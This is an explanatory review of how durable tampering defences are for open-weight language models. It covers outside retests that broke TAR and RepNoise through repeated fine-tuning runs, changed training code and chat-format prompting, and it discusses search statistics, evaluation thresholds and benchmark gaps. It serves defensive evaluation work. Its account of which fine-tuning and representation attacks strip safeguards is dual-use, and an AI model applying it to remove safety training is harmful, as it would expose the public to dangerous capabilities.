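In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found that defences held up much less well in outside tests than in their designers' own. Papers on defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

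Part of this gap may come from counting examples rather than training steps. A step normally uses several examples, so at 20 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 500 steps. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Qi and colleagues report a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps, and they broke it with far fewer. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, claim resistance to hundreds of steps in their published abstract.

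Qi and colleagues retested TAR and RepNoise, the second of which tries to turn a model's representations of harmful material into noise. They used the models the designers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack the designers claimed their methods could withstand. They found several reasons why their results differed from the designers' results.

Chance can affect whether a defence appears durable. The original tests of the RepNoise defence always presented the attacker's data in the same order, so repeating a test gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the original result fell within the range of the five results. But in several cases, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on another defence, TAR, that had originally failed or only partly succeeded.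 In each case, the best of five runs raised accuracy on hazardous biology questions above 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

Ordinary differences in software and training settings also affected whether attacks succeeded. Attacks generally worked more reliably with a widely used training program than with the designers' code. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. If so, this effect would protect only against attackers whose training became unstable.

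The standard question format hid some of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. In that format, an early version of the TAR model answered the biology questions no better than chance. When Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy was above 45%.

Finally, the main TAR results were averages over 28 attacks, most of them variations on one approach. Only two were of a type that both teams found could defeat the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25%, the level of guessing, and two raised it to 70%, the average would be 28%. That would make the defence look successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

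Designers can miss attacks without being dishonest. They know their defence well, but they tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and outsiders have more reason to look for others.

### How searching changes the odds

A claim that a safeguard is durable should include the number of trials used to test it. If each independent trial has a 5% chance of defeating the safeguard, an attacker who runs 40 trials has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). A designer who runs only five trials will see no success about 77% of the time, so the two could test the same model carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

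If all 40 trials fail, the testers can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per trial is below about 7%, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 5%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, they would need about 300 trials with no successes.

Real trials aren't independent. A search program that learns from earlier results should succeed sooner than calculated. Forty trials of one kind of attack may all fail for the same reason, which would make them weak evidence about other kinds. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour found by varying a model's inputs is only a lower bound on the worst it could do, and the same is true of a search over weight changes.

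Attackers can also make each trial longer. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring the model's harmfulness and ability repeatedly during the attack, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. The testing framework *TamperTest* also takes measurements throughout fine-tuning and combines them into one measure of resistance. The number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a claim should also state how much time and money the attack took.

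Whether a defence counts as successful can depend entirely on how much ability the model is allowed to lose. Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, a defence meant to ruin a model's abilities if someone trained it on harmful data. In one test, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of 13%. Because that loss exceeded 10%, the defence succeeded under a 10% limit, but it failed under a 20% limit.

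### Matching the evidence to the claim

Three common claims about durability need different tests.

| Claim | Weight changes to test | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Safe after compression | Every compressed format that the claim covers | Answers that became harmful and answers that became safe, for each format |
| Safe after ordinary customisation | Many realistic, harmless datasets, with repeated runs | The typical result and the share of runs that fail |
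| Resistant to deliberate removal | Several kinds of attack, with many trials, by outside testers who know how the defence works | The worst result among versions that stay capable, next to an undefended model |

The claim that safety survives compression is the easiest to check, because a developer can test the exact copies that users will run, without searching through possible weight changes. The claim should cover only the formats tested, because formats with the same number of bits can affect refusals differently.

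Customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes aren't trying to make it harmful, so the frequency of failure matters more than the worst case. If 59 fine-tuning runs on a fair sample of customers' datasets all leave the model safe, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would fail. That may not be enough, because if 1,000 customers each fine-tune a model, a 5% failure rate would produce 50 unsafe models. The tests should also cover values such as honesty, which can survive further training that weakens refusals.

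An attacker who sets out to remove a model's safeguards needs to succeed only once, and can then share the altered weights with everyone else. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a realistic claim of durability is about how much effort removal takes.

A model that passes the hardest test may still fail an easier one, because real tests cover only some of the possible weight changes. Qi and colleagues found that a small set of harmless examples largely undid RepNoise, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Training TAR's model on material it was never meant to forget also brought back much of its hazardous knowledge. Such a model could pass a test of deliberate attacks and still lose its safeguards when an ordinary customer fine-tunes it.

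A defence that works against benign fine-tuning may not work against malicious tampering. On TamperBench, CRL reduced the harm from the first but did almost nothing against the second. Resistance to fine-tuning also doesn't protect a model against changes that need no training. In *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, manipulating the prompts or internal representations of three models, including one with a defence against harmful fine-tuning, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers.

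### What TamperBench leaves out

TamperBench's nine kinds of tampering don't include quantization, pruning or model merging, so its results can't support a claim about compression. It also measures only harmful answers, not honesty or other values.

Even for harmful answers, the score doesn't show how dangerous they are. *Fool's Gold* (2026) observes that such benchmarks test whether safety survives, not whether the extracted content is true. A model could confidently give useless instructions and still get a high score.

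This matters most for safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, which Hossain and colleagues left out of their experiments. An attacker might train such a model to stop refusing but still get wrong answers from it, so a test of this safeguard has to measure whether the model can give correct ones.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has produced more durable safeguards when developers removed whole areas of science, but not when they tried to remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes filtering as useful but not unbreakable. For example, a model that lacks the filtered knowledge may still use it when someone supplies a relevant document in the prompt.

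The evidence on large models is thin. Hossain and colleagues ran a smaller search on two of them, using one or two kinds of attack. Under the attack tried on both, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller counterpart. The larger models were no more resistant in these tests, but the largest open models have several times as many weights as either of them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.
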